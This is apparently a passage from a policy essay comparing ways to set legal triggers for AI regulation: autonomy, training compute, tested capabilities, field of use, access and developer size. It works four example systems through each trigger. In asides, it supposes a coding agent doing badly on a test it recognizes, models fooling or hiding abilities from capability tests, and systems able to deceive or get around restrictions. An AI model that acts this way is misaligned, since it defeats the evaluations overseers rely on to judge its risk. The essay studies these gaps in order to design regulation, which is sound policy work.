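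His definition of strong autonomy covers any system that can work through many steps without much supervision or "can easily be made to" do so. A coding agent therefore has strong autonomy even if its user approves every command, because the user could turn the approvals off. But this makes autonomy a kind of capability, describing what the system could do alone, so the tiers don't reflect how carefully a company supervises its agents.

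The definition also makes chat assistants hard to classify. Anyone with the right software can turn a good language model into an agent, so a chat assistant could fall into RT-3 unless its provider prevents such use. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

Counting strengths seems to put Waymo's taxis in a higher tier than a model that designs better viruses than any human expert, which is odd. Waymo's crash record suggests that its taxis drive at least as well as competent people, so they seem to be strong in both autonomy and intelligence, which puts them in RT-2. The virology model is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in RT-1. Aguirre says in a footnote that such a system "should probably go in a higher tier", even if it is narrow and passive. That exception is sensible, but it means that the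 three properties don't cover catastrophic misuse by themselves.

### Profiles and risk scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy. Goal complexity rises as a system has to break a goal into more and harder parts. Efficacy is how much the system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. A system that acts only inside a simulation gets a lower efficacy rating than one with the same degree of control over physical objects, and a system that acts through people falls in between.

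| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo taxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These models are old, but the ratings still show why adding them up would be a mistake. The taxi would get the highest total, 14, and Claude would get 13, although a general-purpose agent that can use a computer could cause a catastrophe in many more ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use each dimension to choose a different safeguard. Autonomy determines how closely people should monitor a system, and efficacy determines how strong the safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want. Generality helps to show whether the rules of a single industry are enough.

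They also advise regulators to reassess a system when its tools or surroundings change, since an upgrade can give the same model a very different profile. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) proposes risk-based rules that use a similar set of variables: autonomy, decision complexity, adaptability and potential impact.

Narayanan and Nagaraj do combine their variables into one number. Let *I* be the harm an agent could do, from 1 to 10, and *A* its autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). Let *T* be the total weight of its tools, with a maximum of 20. The risk score is:

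*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 go in the top tier and need the most testing, and those that score below 15.2 go in the bottom tier.

Capping *T* prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the 17 invented agents in their simulation only reads documents but has 60 tools for doing so. It scores 9.2 and stays in the bottom tier. If the formula added the uncapped tool weights to *I* × *A*, this agent would score 32 and rank above the agent that values the bank's collateral, which would score 29.

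Multiplying by autonomy causes a bigger problem. The simulated agent that executes trades has *I* = 10, *A* = 5 and *T* = 13, so it scores 35.2. If the bank made an employee approve every trade, *A* would fall to 1 and the score to 11.2, which would move the agent from the top tier to the bottom. Every agent with *A* = 1 is in the bottom tier, because the highest score it can get is 14.

A bank might accept this if its employees review trades carefully. But the formula gives the same credit for approval by the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands. The formula would work even worse for misuse, since an assistant that designs weapons would stay in the bottom tier as long as the attacker approved each step. Narayanan and Nagaraj designed the score for banks, not for catastrophes, and their example of an impact of 10 already assumes that nobody confirms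 the action. A legislature that borrowed the formula would need to stop human approval from canceling out extreme potential harm.

### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act combines a number with a judgment. A general-purpose model that exceeds 10²⁵ training operations "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", which brings in the duties to evaluate it and report incidents. Its developer can argue that the model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act:

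- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- test results and capabilities, including adaptability, autonomy and the tools the model can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

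Autonomy is only part of one criterion, which also covers access to tools. The Commission can treat it as evidence that a model is dangerous, but the Act gives it no fixed weight and sets no level at which it becomes decisive.

The arrangement makes good use of compute. The number gives developers an early and fairly clear signal, and officials can use the other criteria to correct some of its errors. However, the Commission has to notice a small model before designating it, and developers can't easily predict what officials will decide. The designation also applies only to general-purpose models, so it might not cover a specialized program for designing toxins.

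### What happened to autonomy in company frameworks

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe which capabilities would make them add safeguards. Autonomy was prominent in the early versions. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger protection for a model that showed "low-level autonomous capabilities", even if it gave no help with weapons. OpenAI's first framework, published the same year, tracked "model autonomy" alongside persuasion, hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented computers.

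All three companies then replaced general autonomy with something more specific:

| Company | Revision | New place of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | A checkpoint that leads to more testing, with a separate threshold for automating AI research |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A subject for further research, while AI self-improvement became a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | No threshold of its own, but new ones for reasoning that could help a model undermine human control |

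Anthropic's checkpoint was the ability to do a range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Models have since gone far beyond that, and customers now pay for agents because the agents can work alone. Because every leading product crosses this threshold, it no longer helps a company decide which of its models need special care. Automating AI research is a narrower ability with a clearer route to danger, because it could speed up AI progress so much that people can't make the resulting systems safe in time.

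These companies know their models better than any regulator does, so their move away from general autonomy is some evidence against using it as a trigger. The evidence is weak because they also sell autonomous agents and would lose money if autonomy itself triggered restrictions. The frameworks also mostly measured whether a model could act alone. They included little about how far a customer should let it, which is what an autonomy limit is meant to set.

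### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

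The bill would also ban systems with any one of six warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

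None of these capabilities depends on how closely anyone supervises the system, so the list covers a chatbot that helps design a virus as well as an agent that rewrites its own code. This avoids the main weakness of an autonomy limit. An older Senate bill, S. 2938, uses autonomy more directly. Its definition of superintelligence includes both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation.

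The Sanders–Casar list covers a great deal because a single warning sign is enough for a ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors have said today's models can hack into computers and automate research, so the bill would seem to outlaw products already in use. It covers possessing and funding such systems as well as building them, and recklessness could be enough to make someone guilty of a crime. The ability to deceive may be the broadest sign, because almost any good language model can write a convincing lie.

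The sponsors might answer that they intend this, since they want to stop advanced development until there are rules for it. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. A list that triggered testing or licensing would fit those aims better than one that triggers a ban, because a company would lose some time and money, rather than its product, if the list were mistaken.

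Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Reason notes that the original bill uses this term once without defining it, so a narrower bill would depend heavily on a definition nobody has yet written.

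### Four systems under every variable

The errors are easier to compare on particular systems. Suppose a legislature wants a law against catastrophic risk that includes misuse, and has to decide whether it should cover these four:

- A biological design tool from a small laboratory. It returns the design of a dangerous virus in one step and used little computation in training.
- A driverless taxi from a large company. It works without supervision, but existing road law deals with its main dangers.
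- A coding agent that runs on a leading model. It has internet access, is good at hacking, and works without anyone approving its steps.
- A chat assistant that runs on the same model. It returns only text, but it could give expert help to someone making a weapon.

The law should cover all of them except the taxi. The table assumes that each variable has a sensible threshold and that people measure it correctly. The field-of-use rule lists biology, nuclear weapons and critical infrastructure, and the access rule covers systems that can reach many outside computers.

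| Variable | Biological tool | Taxi | Coding agent | Chat assistant | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Cover | Leave out | Cover | Cover | |
| Autonomy | Leaves out | Covers | Covers | Leaves out | 3 |
| Training compute | Leaves out | Leaves out | Covers | Covers | 1 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Covers | Leaves out | Covers | Covers | 0 |
| Field of use | Covers | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out | 2 |
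| Access and permissions | Leaves out | Leaves out | Covers | Leaves out | 2 |
| Size of developer | Leaves out | Covers | Covers | Covers | 2 |

Autonomy does worst here, partly because two of the four systems are dangerous only through misuse. If the law aimed only at loss of control, it should not cover the biological tool or, probably, the chat assistant. The only error of a rule based on autonomy would then be covering the taxi, and limiting the rule to general-purpose systems would fix that. A rule based on access would then have no errors, while rules based on compute or developer size would wrongly cover the chat assistant.

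Tested capabilities get a perfect score because the table assumes that the tests work. In practice, the small laboratory might never test its tool, and the coding agent might do badly on a test it recognized. The coding agent and the chat assistant also get the same capability result because they run on the same model, although only the agent can attack a network by itself. A regulator could learn from a capability test that both need attention, but not that they need different safeguards.

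### Combining the variables

How a law combines its variables matters as much as which variables it uses. A rule that applies only to systems with every listed property will miss more of the dangerous systems, and a rule that applies to systems with any one of them will cover more of the harmless ones. Suppose a law uses three properties, and each test gives the right answer 90% of the time, independently of the others. The first rule will then miss about 27% of the systems that have all three properties, and the second will cover about 27% of the systems that have none.

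| Rule | Chance of missing a system with all three properties | Chance of covering a system with none |
|---|---|---|
| All three required | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any one is enough | 0.1% | 27% |

Real errors would not be independent, because a model that hid one ability might hide them all. Still, the table suggests using broad rules for light duties, such as registration and testing, and narrow rules for burdensome ones, such as a limit on how long an agent may run.

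A law could do this in stages:

1. Require testing if a model exceeds a compute threshold or if its developer designed it for a dangerous field, such as virology.
2. If the tests find a dangerous capability, require safeguards against misuse, such as checks on customers, regardless of how autonomous the system is.
3. If the system can also act through tools, restrict its access to what its job requires.
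4. If the job requires dangerous access, require human approval for irreversible actions and monitoring for the rest.

These stages give the right answer for all four systems. The taxi goes no further than the first stage. The biological tool and the chat assistant stop at the second, with safeguards against misuse. The coding agent reaches the third, where the company would have to justify its internet access, and the fourth if it needs that access to change important systems. Autonomy matters only at the fourth stage, where a person's approval is most likely to prevent harm and requests should be rare enough for that person to read them.

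The stages leave gaps. A small model with a dangerous ability outside the listed fields would go untested, and so would a downloaded model that somebody had secretly retrained. Dangerous narrow systems, such as trading routers and nuclear launch systems, would need their own rules. A model that fooled the capability tests would also skip every later safeguard. A cautious legislature might therefore restrict access for all general-purpose agents, whatever their test results. This would cost more but wouldn't depend on a single test.

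Each added variable creates another boundary for lawyers to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, with six levels each, allow 1,296 different profiles, too many for a statute to treat separately. Under the staged rule, companies would answer only a few questions, and most would be finished after the first. But assessing the few that continued would require evaluators who understand biology and hacking, auditors who can inspect permissions, and an agency that can update the thresholds as models improve. Few governments now have enough people with these skills. A compute threshold requires little more than a reporting form and someone to check the calculations, which helps explain why lawmakers keep choosing it despite its errors.
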